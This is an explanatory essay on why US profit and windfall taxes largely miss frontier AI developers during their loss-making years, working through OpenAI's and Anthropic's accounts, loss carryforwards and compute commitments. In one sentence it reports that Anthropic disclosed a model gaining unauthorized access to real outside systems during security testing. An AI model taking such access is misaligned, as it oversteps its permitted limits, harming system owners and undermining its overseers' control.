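# Why taxes on realized profits miss the loss-making phase of frontier AI racing

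## Profit taxes and the decisions made before profit

A profit tax is a tax on a company's taxable income, which is its revenue minus the costs that the law lets it deduct. The US federal corporate income tax rate is 21%. In 2026, legislators, economists and some AI executives proposed new taxes on artificial intelligence, including higher profit taxes and windfall taxes, which are extra taxes on profits above a high threshold. Some people hope that taxing AI would slow the race between frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Racing means speeding up development, or cutting precautions, because a rival might get there first.

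OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, as Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI*. A profit tax meant to slow the AI race would therefore collect nothing from them while they race at a loss. Their competitors Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta make large profits from other businesses, so a higher rate could affect them immediately, although Ramzanali puts their effective federal rates at only 7.9% and 3.6%.

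### How a profit tax works

Suppose a developer takes in $100 million in a year and has $80 million of deductible costs. Its taxable income is $20 million, and at a 21% rate it owes $4.2 million. If its deductible costs are $130 million instead, it has a $30 million loss and owes nothing. Under US rules, the government does not normally pay the developer for that loss, but the developer can deduct it from income in later years (a loss carryforward).

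*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes a windfall tax as a tax on returns above some level of ordinary profit, aimed at the unusually high gains that come from market power, scarcity or a crisis. If the threshold is $1 billion and a company earns $1.5 billion, the extra rate applies to $500 million. A loss-making developer is therefore further from owing a windfall tax than an ordinary profit tax, because it must become profitable and then exceed the threshold.

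Both taxes apply to realized profit, which is money earned from actual sales, and not to increases in what investors would pay for the company. For example, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, press reports said it was seeking a valuation of between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, while its accounts for the first half of the year showed an operating loss of $693 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

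Governments have practical reasons for waiting to tax profit until it is realized. Auditors can check sales and invoices, but future profit is a guess. A company that has made a profit can usually find the cash to pay tax on it, and a venture that fails never owes tax on gains it only hoped for. Faivre and Cen say more generally that whatever a tax applies to should be measurable and verifiable, and that valuation is a standing difficulty.

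They also note that corporate income taxes exist mainly to raise revenue and do not separate socially useful gains from harmful ones. A developer that made $1 billion in profit after a year of careful testing owes the same tax as one that made it by skipping the tests. Spending on safety staff reduces taxable income by the same amount as equal spending on extra engineers to ship the product sooner.

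### What developers decide, and when

Most of the race consists of decisions about how large a training run to attempt, how much computing power to contract for, when to release a model, and how much to spend on safety.

A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and its cost depends largely on its size. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on computing and infrastructure for research on future models, which had yet to earn anything. That was about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving paying customers.

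Computing contracts reach even further ahead. In a filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic put its purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with payments running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). OpenAI gave investors a compute target of $600 billion in February 2026 and revised it to $856 billion in July, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. From 2026 to 2030, the company expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*.

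These totals overstate how firmly the companies are committed. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX, which owns xAI, $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Other contracts are much stricter. Kahn notes that Anthropic owes much of its cloud spending however little its customers use. A tax that arrives in several years could still influence whether a developer keeps an agreement like the one with SpaceX, but it would come too late to undo the strict ones.

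Decisions about release dates and safety spending are less visible in the accounts, but developers also make them before they are profitable. An earlier release brings in customers sooner and leaves less time for testing. Safety work uses staff and computing power that could otherwise go into the next model. Faivre and Cen argue that developers don't account for the cost of catastrophic risk, which falls on everyone else, when they make release and scaling decisions. The danger can also arise before a developer is profitable. Nolan reports that Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its model gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security testing, while the company was still making losses.

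Anthropic's published figures give a timeline:

| When | Decision or payment | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January to June 2026 | Anthropic spends $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models | Kahn |
| May 2026 | It agrees to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | Bloomberg Government |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due | EconoTimes |
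| By the end of 2030 | The running total reaches $451.6 billion | EconoTimes |
| 2031 to 2045 | Nearly all of the remaining $449.3 billion follows | EconoTimes |
| No date announced | First year with taxable profit; the company expects its losses to continue | Nolan |

Only the bottom row triggers a profit tax. The rows above it affect when that happens, because a developer that buys more computing power delays its own profit. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the swing to the computing purchases named in the title. Tax may have played no part in that choice, but a developer that races faster may still go longer without paying a profit tax.

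### Who wants to tax AI, and what for

The proposals have different purposes, and the most common is to replace tax revenue that AI may reduce. Governments rely heavily on taxing work, and AI may do some of that work without a salary to tax. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects the US government to collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes and $404 billion in corporate taxes in 2026. It also describes an April 2026 policy paper in which OpenAI suggested higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, or new taxes related to automated labour, to pay for social programmes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a token tax, a small charge on each unit of text that a model processes.

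Other proposals aim to give the public a share of the gains. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026), Sarah Polcz and Jeremy Bearer-Friend call a tax the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI, and Bearer-Friend has suggested that AI companies pay in stock. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax of that kind on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund. Progressives in Congress, notably Senator Elizabeth Warren, have floated taxes to spread the wealth of the boom (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026).

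People who want to slow AI down have mostly asked for measures other than a profit tax, such as a tax on computing power. The economist Simon Johnson called a compute tax a sensible way "to slow down automation", as quoted by the Cato Institute (2026), which argues against such taxes. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* describes some supporters who hope to delay job losses and other disruption by making computing more expensive. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports the same hope among proponents and objects that a compute tax would push investment abroad.

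Slowing automation is also a different goal from slowing the frontier race. Automation depends on how many businesses adopt existing models, while the race depends on how fast a handful of companies build new ones. A tax on use could cut adoption while developers kept training larger models for customers they expected later.

Slowing AI and raising revenue are conflicting aims. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, a 2026 article for the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, Gordon and Patel argue that a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while a tax that raises serious money probably does little to slow AI down. Suppose a government charges $100 on each of 1,000 units of computing. If nobody changes behaviour, the tax raises $100,000. If the tax cuts use to 400 units, it raises $40,000, so the government gives up $60,000 in revenue for the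 slowdown. Someone concerned only with racing may be happy with that trade, but a finance ministry with displaced workers to support will be less so.

Gordon and Patel treat the windfall tax mainly as a way to raise revenue. They argue that taxing a true windfall leaves the investment behind it intact, and that any real revenue may be years away. Economists generally see leaving investment intact as a virtue, because the government raises money without discouraging anything useful, but it is a defect for anyone who wants less investment in frontier training. The argument depends on the windfall being a true one, however. Strictly, a windfall is a gain that nobody planned for, so a tax on it cannot have affected anyone's plans. A frontier developer's profits are hardly that kind of surprise, since investors are paying now for the chance of them, and if investors also expect the tax, it may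 affect their decisions.

Faivre and Cen add that tax revenue could pay for testing, audits and enforcement, which would help safety even if the tax itself changed no developer's plans. But a profit tax raises nothing from loss-making developers in the years when they are building the models that need testing. Their advice on timing also counts against a profit tax. They say that where harm arises in production and is hard to reverse, a tax meant to change behaviour should fall directly on the activity, close to its source.

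A profit tax does have practical advantages over the alternatives. Tax authorities already know how to assess and audit one, and raising the general rate does not require defining AI. Token taxes do need a definition of what is taxed, and the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin told Bloomberg Government that it is hard to say what one token is. In the United States, Congress can also pass major tax legislation by simple majority, as Faivre and Cen note, while most other regulation needs more votes in the Senate. A policymaker worried about racing might therefore choose a profit tax because it is the tool available.

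### Paying no tax and changing no plans

Even if a profit tax collects nothing from a developer in its loss-making years, it does not follow that the tax leaves the developer's decisions in those years unchanged. The two claims are often made together. Whether the tax collects anything is largely a factual question that can be answered from accounts and tax law, but its effect on decisions has to be established separately.

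Investors look ahead, so a tax on profits can affect decisions made before there are any. Someone who puts $1 billion into a developer in 2026, hoping for a share of its profits in 2032, cares about what will be left after tax. If the government announces in 2026 that it will take another 20% of those profits, and the investor believes it, the investment is immediately worth less, even though the developer won't pay the extra tax for six years. The investor might then offer less money, or the developer might train a smaller model.

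Developers do plan this far ahead. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic has to arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring, EconoTimes reports. Buying too little, he said, could send customers to competitors, and buying too much could leave the company unable to pay. The decision therefore involves both a racing motive and a solvency worry, and both depend on future income.

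How much a future profit tax affects such a company depends on which future it plans for, even if the timing of the tax is the same. Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, which growth should beat about nine times in ten. If the company does size its contracts by what it could afford in that scenario, a tax on high profits would barely lower the limit on those contracts, because there would be few high profits to tax. If investors decide by the average outcome, or by a small chance of an immense one, the tax falls on the very outcomes they are investing for.

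A company may also pay a large tax bill every year and behave just as it would have without one, which is what Gordon and Patel expect of a tax on true windfalls. So tax revenue, or the lack of it, doesn't prove whether a tax slows companies down.

The effect of a profit tax on a developer's earlier decisions depends first on when its first tax bill arrives and how the tax rules treat its losses until then, since later deductions may cancel much of the tax that investors foresee. The next steps are to work out the effect on a single training decision, then on a contest between rivals, and then on share prices and fundraising. The record of other loss-making firms provides a check on these calculations. The remaining questions are whether investors would find a future windfall tax credible and which other taxes fall due sooner.

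## Find out when a developer will first owe profit tax

A developer first owes profit tax for the year in which it has taxable income left after deducting the losses it carried forward. Tax returns are confidential, so estimates of that year have to start from the published accounts. These contain three figures that are better known than taxable income: the operating result, the net result and the cash flow. News stories use "loss" for any of the three, though they can differ by more than $100 billion for one company over the same nine months.

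### From the accounts to taxable income

The operating result is revenue minus running costs, which for a frontier developer are mostly computing and staff. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), which uses audited accounts that the Financial Times verified, reports that OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent about $34 billion. Research and development cost $19.18 billion, more than the company's revenue. Serving customers cost another $7.5 billion, sales and marketing $5.73 billion, and administration $1.57 billion. The operating loss was $20.92 billion.

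Companies often also publish an adjusted operating result that leaves out some costs, usually the shares they give to staff. OpenAI's adjusted loss for the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, puts the excluded share pay at $2.6 billion, bringing the loss to about $13.5 billion. Companies can generally deduct share pay from taxable income, so the adjusted figure is the wrong starting point for a tax estimate.

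The next figure is the net result, which also includes interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. In 2025 OpenAI recorded a $41.55 billion loss on convertible interests and warrants, which are investors' rights to obtain shares later. When the company's valuation rises, those rights become more valuable, and accounting rules require it to record the increase as a loss, although it pays no cash. The rise in OpenAI's valuation roughly tripled its reported loss.

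Most headlines gave OpenAI's 2025 loss as $38.5 billion, a figure that is even harder to use. The total net loss was $60.35 billion, of which OpenAI assigned $21.82 billion to holders of other ownership interests. Someone who subtracts the $41.55 billion revaluation from the headline figure would wrongly conclude that OpenAI made a $3 billion profit, because they would be subtracting the whole revaluation from only part of the loss.

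Cash flow is the money that comes in minus the money that goes out. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, yet its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash, according to the research firm Sacra. About $5.3 billion of the $7.9 billion difference comes from share pay and charitable gifts that count as costs but use no cash. The other $2.5 billion or so must come from interest and from timing, such as customers paying early or Anthropic paying suppliers late. A company with positive cash flow can keep buying computing power without new investors, but the corporate income tax is not based on cash flow.

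Taxable income follows its own rules, and a developer's accounts can differ from them in several large items:

| Item | In the accounts | In US taxable income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in the value of notes that convert into the company's shares | A loss when the value rises | Generally no deduction |
| Pay in shares | A cost spread over the years in which staff earn the shares | Usually a deduction when staff receive the shares, at their value then |
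| Purchased chips and servers | A cost spread over the years of use | Generally a deduction for the whole cost in the first year |
| Gifts to charity | A cost in full | A deduction capped at 10% of taxable income, with the excess usable for five more years |
| Interest earned on cash | Outside the operating result | Taxable |

Suppose a developer has $10 billion of revenue and $6 billion of ordinary costs, and buys $10 billion of chips that will last five years. In its accounts, it spreads the cost of the chips over those five years, so it deducts $2 billion in the first year and reports a $2 billion profit. On its tax return, it deducts all $10 billion in the first year, so it has a $6 billion tax loss and owes nothing. The difference reverses over the next four years, when the developer still records depreciation on the chips in its accounts but has nothing left to deduct for them on its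 tax return. But if it buys more chips every year, its tax deduction for the new chips exceeds the year's depreciation on all its chips, so a company scaling up quickly can report profits for some time before it owes tax.

Operating results can also understate taxable income. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments after its May 2026 fundraising. At an assumed 4% interest rate, that money would earn about $4.9 billion a year in taxable income that the operating result excludes. A small operating loss is therefore weak evidence that a cash-rich developer owes no tax.

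### OpenAI

OpenAI best fits the description of a developer racing at a loss. Its operating loss rose from $8.78 billion in 2024 to $20.92 billion in 2025, and 2026 will be worse. In *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, Dina (2026) reports adjusted losses of $10.1 billion for the second quarter and $10.9 billion for the third. Together, those two losses match the operating loss for all of 2025, even though they exclude share pay.

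OpenAI's revenue rose 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, which implies about $5.7 billion in the first, and then reached $10 billion in the third. Between the second and third quarters, revenue grew by $3.3 billion and costs grew by $4.1 billion, so the adjusted loss grew in dollars even though it fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. If both kept growing by those amounts, the loss would keep shrinking as a share of revenue while getting bigger every quarter, so the falling percentage is not a sign that profit is near. OpenAI can become profitable only if its revenue grows by more dollars than its costs, and that depends largely on how much computing it decides to buy.

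In 2025, OpenAI forecast that it would become profitable around 2030. Such forecasts quickly go out of date, and OpenAI has since planned for $278 billion of net cash spending by 2030. Even if it becomes profitable on schedule, its first large tax bill would come later because it could deduct earlier losses.

It is unclear how much of those earlier losses belongs to OpenAI for tax purposes. Until OpenAI restructured in October 2025, investors held interests in a limited liability company (LLC) under a non-profit parent. By default, US law treats an LLC with several owners as a partnership, which pays no income tax. Its owners report their shares of its profit or loss on their own tax returns. An LLC can also choose to be taxed as a corporation, and it then keeps its losses.

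If OpenAI's LLC followed the default tax treatment, its profitable investors may already have used some of the early losses, within limits, to reduce their own tax, and OpenAI can't deduct those losses again. Its operating losses for 2024 and 2025 total $29.7 billion. At a 21% rate, they would reduce its later tax by about $6.2 billion if it kept all of them, and by less if some went to investors.

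OpenAI's accounts contain a hint but no answer. They assign $3.74 billion of its 2024 loss and $17.87 billion of its 2025 loss to "noncontrolling members capital", and "members" is the legal word for the owners of an LLC. Zitron writes that it is unclear what the line means. Whatever it means, it records how the accounts divided the loss, and a tax return may divide it differently. The income tax note in a prospectus would probably settle the matter, but OpenAI was still preparing its share offering in November 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

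### Anthropic

Anthropic's operating losses are no longer large relative to its revenue. They were under 4% of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, whereas OpenAI's were 160% of revenue in 2025. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion for the same nine months and attributes most of it to the rising value of convertible debt. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company lost $42 billion in 2025, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge.

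| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half | $16.3 billion | –$0.7 billion | –$80.7 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | –$0.6 billion | –$23.3 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter net loss had little to do with its business. Of the $23.3 billion loss, $21.9 billion was a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The operating loss was $0.6 billion, which leaves about $0.8 billion for everything else, including interest and any income tax. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable on the grounds that its operations bring in cash and that the notes behind the huge losses have in effect already become shares.

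That goes a little too far for tax purposes, since Anthropic did make an operating loss over the nine months. But the loss is small enough that differences between accounting and tax rules could turn it into a profit. In the third quarter, Anthropic recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. If the 10% cap blocked the entire deduction for now, the nine-month operating loss of $1.26 billion would become a profit of about $0.7 billion. Interest on the company's cash would increase that profit.

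Other differences can make taxable profit lower than accounting profit. If staff received shares worth $10 billion during the year, Anthropic could deduct roughly that amount, even if it had recorded a much smaller cost in its accounts when it promised the shares. A share offering can bring many such deductions into one year, because some companies promise staff shares that they hand over only once the company goes public.

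Past losses can also delay the tax. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). US law taxes such a company separately from its shareholders, so its losses stay with the company instead of passing to investors, as an LLC's can. Without the accounting charge, Anthropic's 2025 loss was about $8 billion. If its tax loss that year was similar, it could earn roughly that much before owing the full tax, although US rules let past losses cancel only most of a year's income. At the pace of its profitable second quarter, when it made $974 million, that would take about two years. Faster growth would shorten that, and a large deduction for shares could add years to it.

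This estimate is rough, but readers can check it against the income tax note in Anthropic's prospectus. US accounting rules require the note to list the company's tax losses carried forward and when they expire. It also gives the company's unused tax credits and its tax expense for the year. These figures are a better guide to when Anthropic will first pay profit tax than headlines about its losses.

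#### How compute commitments could delay the first bill

Anthropic's profit could disappear again because it has promised to buy so much computing power. Its filing of 2 November 2026 listed $69.8 billion of commitments due between October 2026 and September 2027, MarketWatch reports, and its filing eight days later raised the figure slightly. That is slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. Sacra puts its annualized revenue at $80 billion in October, which would leave only about $10 billion for staff, sales and all other costs. Anthropic needs revenue to keep growing quickly to make any taxable profit in 2027. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) concludes that the company's annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments.

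Anthropic can get out of some of the commitments. EconoTimes reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total at the start of November came with termination rights or unmet conditions. But the total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount. Tully finds that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70%, by value, of seven large contracts worth $630 billion.

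Whether a developer rents or buys its chips also affects when it owes tax. When Anthropic rents capacity, it generally deducts the rent for the period in which it uses the machines. Tully reports that it has started, in some cases, to buy chips and install them in data centres that other companies operate. This approach is new, since Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026. If it buys chips on a large scale, it can deduct their cost immediately, which would delay its first large tax bill even as its reported results looked better.

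However, Anthropic's margins could widen quickly if it replaces the short-notice computing behind its third-quarter loss with cheaper capacity. That computing cost $5.0 billion, much more than comparable capacity would cost under long contracts. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company expects to replace it at lower cost as its own dedicated infrastructure comes online.

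#### What Anthropic's results do to the argument

The claim that a profit tax misses the loss-making phase depends on a long gap between racing and profit. OpenAI forecasts a gap of at least four years. Anthropic's may be only a year or two, and on some assumptions it could owe a small amount of profit tax for 2026. If Congress raised the profit tax rate in 2027, the higher rate could start to reduce Anthropic's income while it was still buying computing power for its next few models. It is therefore out of date to treat frontier developers as a single loss-making group.

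The gap might also close at a dangerous moment. Rijo reports that Anthropic added a warning to its filing in November that it may "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated AI progress. If so, AI would start to speed up its own development around the time Anthropic starts to pay tax. Someone who thinks that period matters most for safety has less reason to dismiss a profit tax because of its timing.

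A profit tax is still a poor brake, because a company near break-even has unusual control over whether it owes anything. If Anthropic expects $3 billion of taxable income and spends another $3 billion on computing for research before the year ends, it owes nothing for that year. At a 21% rate, the extra spending saves it $630 million in tax but leaves it $2.37 billion out of pocket, so the tax alone is no reason to spend the money. But a developer that wants more computing anyway gets it at a discount, and the tax authority collects nothing until later.

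### Developers inside larger companies

xAI belongs to SpaceX, so its losses are mixed with the results of a rocket and satellite business. A US parent can generally file one tax return with the subsidiaries of which it owns at least 80%. If SpaceX's other businesses make taxable profits, xAI's losses reduce the tax on them in the same year, and xAI has no need to wait for profits of its own. If the whole group makes a tax loss, it carries the loss forward as OpenAI would.

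The second case looks more likely now. SpaceX lost $4.28 billion in a single quarter, according to Stoculator's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*, and has warned investors that it may not become profitable. That figure is a net loss, so it has the same weaknesses as a guide to tax as the other figures. SpaceX is also investing heavily in equipment, which tends to produce large tax deductions early. Anthropic's monthly payments to SpaceX for computing reduce Anthropic's taxable income and increase SpaceX's, but they don't lead to a tax bill for either company while both are making tax losses.

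The situation is different when the supplier is profitable. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, about half of OpenAI's total costs. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out that Microsoft is both OpenAI's largest computing supplier and one of its investors. Microsoft pays tax on its profit from its sales to OpenAI. If its margin were 25%, it would make $4.3 billion on them and owe about $0.9 billion at a 21% rate. A profit tax can therefore collect money from the AI race while the developer owes nothing. A higher rate might also slow the race a little if suppliers charged more or built less in response.

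Google has no loss-making phase because it pays for its AI research from the profits of its advertising and other businesses. It can deduct the research from those profits immediately, so an extra $1 billion of research costs it about $790 million after tax if the deduction saves the full 21%. Ramzanali estimates that its parent company's effective tax rate is only 7.9%, which suggests that it already has many deductions and credits, so the saving on the next dollar could be smaller. A higher profit tax would take more of Google's income but also increase the tax it saves by deducting research.

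The four developers stand as follows, with the tax positions as estimates from their accounts:

| Developer | Operating result | Likely US profit tax position | What is unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Loss of $20.92 billion in 2025; adjusted loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Owes nothing now, and probably little before the 2030s | Whether it or its investors own the tax losses from before October 2025 |
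| Anthropic | Loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026 | Near break-even; a small bill is possible for 2026 and a large one within a few years if growth continues | Its tax losses carried forward, and the size of its deductions for staff shares |
| xAI (SpaceX) | No separate figure; SpaceX as a whole had a net loss of $4.28 billion in one quarter | Probably owes nothing while the group makes tax losses | xAI's own result and the group's taxable income |
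| Google | Large profits, mainly from other businesses | Owes tax now | How much tax its next dollar of AI spending saves |

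## Follow a loss through the tax rules

Each dollar of tax loss that OpenAI carries forward can save it up to 21 cents of tax in a later year. A few rules determine whether and when a developer gets that saving.

### One dollar of loss

The main rules are in the Internal Revenue Code's *§ 172. Net operating loss deduction*. Losses made in 2018 or later never expire, but they can offset at most 80% of a company's taxable income in a profitable year. A developer with $1 billion of taxable income and $40 billion of such losses deducts $800 million and owes 21% of the remaining $200 million, which is $42 million, or 4.2% of its income. Larger past losses would not reduce that tax.

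A company generally can't use a loss to reclaim tax that it paid in an earlier year. The exceptions cover farm losses, insurers other than life insurers, and losses made from 2018 to 2020. The rule matters most to a developer near break-even, such as Anthropic. If it made $5 billion of taxable profit in 2027, with no past losses left to deduct, and then lost $5 billion in 2028, it would pay $1.05 billion for 2027 and recover that money only through lower tax on later profits. Moving some of its 2028 spending into 2027 would have left it better off, which is one more reason for such a developer to buy computing power early.

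A company also can't save its losses for a year with a higher tax rate, because it must use each one in the earliest year with taxable income that the loss can offset. It can postpone some deductions before they become part of a loss, since the immediate write-offs for research and equipment are optional. If Congress announced a much higher rate for 2030, a developer might postpone more of its deductions to the 2030s and perhaps owe a little tax sooner.

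The government pays no interest on unused losses. A tax saving of 21 cents in four years is worth about 14 cents today to an investor who requires a return of 10% a year. If the developer fails before it makes a profit, the loss usually saves no tax.

Congress has changed these rules. In 2017 it created the 80% cap, abolished the general right to carry a loss back two years and removed the 20-year expiry date. In 2020 it suspended the cap until 2021 and let companies carry losses made in 2018 through 2020 back five years, which gave some companies refunds during the pandemic.

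### A six-year schedule

Suppose a developer loses $20 billion, $15 billion and $5 billion in its first three years, and then makes $10 billion, $30 billion and $50 billion. All the figures are for tax purposes, in billions of dollars:

| Year | Result before past losses | Past losses deducted | Taxable income | Tax at 21% | Losses left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | –20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
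| 2 | –15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| 3 | –5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.42 | 32 |
| 5 | 30 | 24 | 6 | 1.26 | 8 |
| 6 | 50 | 8 | 42 | 8.82 | 0 |

The first large tax bill comes in year six, two years after the developer becomes profitable. Over the whole period, the developer pays $10.5 billion, or 21% of its combined profit of $50 billion. The 80% cap affects only the timing of the tax. Because of the cap, the developer has already paid $1.68 billion by the end of year five, when its profits have just made up for its losses.

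Raising the rate to 35% would add $0.28 billion to the tax bill in year four, $0.84 billion in year five and $5.88 billion in year six. It would also make the old losses more valuable, because the $40 billion would save $14 billion in tax instead of $8.4 billion. A government that raised the rate in year three, hoping to restrain the developer, would receive 84% of the extra money in year six.

### What makes the tax loss larger

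Developers can deduct most of what they spend on racing in the year they spend it. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Interim Guidance and Adjustments Under the Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax* explains that section 174A of the tax code again allows this for research done in the United States, in tax years beginning after 31 December 2024. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 added the section. Developers must still deduct the cost of research done abroad over 15 years.

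From 2022 to 2024, federal tax law required companies to spread the cost of domestic research over five years and let them deduct only 10% of it in the first. A developer with $4 billion of revenue, $10 billion of domestic research and $2 billion of other costs would have had an $8 billion loss in its accounts. On its tax return, it could have deducted only $1 billion of the research, leaving $1 billion of taxable income and a tax bill of up to $210 million. The profit tax could therefore reach a developer that was racing at a large loss.

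The 2025 act also let companies deduct their leftover domestic research costs, either all in 2025 or split between 2025 and 2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The developer in the example could deduct its remaining $9 billion on top of its current research costs. Tax losses may therefore be much larger than operating losses for 2025 and much smaller for 2024.

Section 168(k) generally lets a company deduct the whole cost of equipment such as chips and servers in the first year, if the company acquired it after 19 January 2025. The company usually has to deduct the cost of the data centre building over 39 years.

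Pay in shares can also produce a tax deduction larger than the expense in the company's accounts, as it may at Anthropic. If staff receive shares worth $8 billion, the company can generally deduct that amount, and the staff owe federal income tax on it at rates of up to 37%. The government can therefore collect more from the staff than it eventually loses through the company's deduction. Once a company's shares trade publicly, it can deduct no more than $1 million a year for the pay of each top executive, and from 2027 that limit also covers the next five highest-paid employees.

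Unlike deductions, research credits reduce the tax bill itself. Under the simpler of two methods, the credit is 14% of qualifying research costs above half of their average over the previous three years. If those costs averaged $5 billion and then rose to $15 billion, the credit would be $1.75 billion, before a reduction that prevents a double benefit. A company can keep unused credits for 20 years, but credits can generally cancel only about three-quarters of its regular tax. With enough credits, the developer in the six-year schedule could cut its year-six bill from $8.82 billion to about $2.2 billion.

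#### Why the largest reported losses don't count

Revaluation charges on convertible notes add almost nothing to a tax loss. If investors exchange $1 billion of notes for shares worth $5 billion, their $4 billion gain comes from the other shareholders, who now own a smaller part of the company. Under US tax law, a company generally has no gain or loss when it issues its own shares, so the developer can't deduct the $4 billion.

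Most of Anthropic's reported loss for the first half of 2026 was of this kind, according to KSL's *Anthropic logged net loss of over $80 billion in first half of 2026* (2026). If Anthropic could deduct $80 billion of such charges, it could avoid $16.8 billion of later tax, so anyone estimating its first tax bill has to exclude them.

### Renting compute and owning it

Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic had $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases. Dina puts its largely non-cancellable computing commitments at $518 billion. Signing those contracts did not give Anthropic a tax deduction of that size. It will take the deductions over the years in which it uses the capacity, alongside the revenue it hopes to earn.

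A developer that buys $10 billion of chips can add the full $10 billion to its tax loss at once, while one that rents the same chips for $2.5 billion a year adds only $2.5 billion in the first year. But a developer with no taxable income has to wait to benefit from the larger loss.

A profitable cloud company that buys those chips saves $2.1 billion of tax in the same year, assuming it can use the whole deduction. It can pass some of that saving to the developer through lower rent. The tax rules therefore favour having profitable companies own the chips and loss-making developers rent them. Rent for computers used in qualifying research can also count toward the research credit, while the price of a purchased chip cannot. Tax law may treat a lease as a purchase, whatever the contract calls it, if the developer takes on most of the benefits and risks of ownership.

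### When the owners change

Developers raise a lot of money by issuing shares, which can restrict their use of old losses. Plante Moran's *How Section 382 can unexpectedly impact NOL carryforwards* (2025) says that Congress wanted to discourage buying a company just for its losses. Section 382 can also affect a company that nobody buys.

Under § 382 of the Internal Revenue Code, an ownership change happens when shareholders with at least 5% of the shares increase their combined holding by more than 50 percentage points, usually measured over three years. Shareholders below 5% generally count together as one. Suppose a young developer sells new investors a 25% stake, then another 25% and then 20%, all within three years. After dilution, the new investors own 55%. If they all count toward the test, the developer has had an ownership change.

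From then on, it can deduct earlier losses each year only up to its value just before the change multiplied by an interest rate that the government publishes. At an assumed rate of 3.5%, a developer worth $10 billion could use $350 million a year, and $5 billion of old losses would take more than 14 years to use. A developer worth $1 trillion could use $35 billion a year, so the limit would hardly affect it. The limit is therefore tightest for developers with low valuations at the time of the change. If the new owners close the business within two years, the limit normally falls to zero.

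An ownership change can make the first large tax bill come earlier. If the developer in the six-year schedule had an ownership change at the end of year three, when it was worth $200 billion, it could use only $7 billion of its losses a year. Its tax would rise to $0.63 billion in year four and $4.83 billion in year five, and it would have $19 billion of losses left after year six.

### The minimum tax on book income

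Since 2023, the United States has had a second profit tax, the corporate alternative minimum tax, which starts from the profit in a company's published accounts. A large company pays either the regular tax or 15% of its adjusted accounting income, whichever is greater, according to Jane Gravelle's *The 15% Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax* (Congressional Research Service, 2023).

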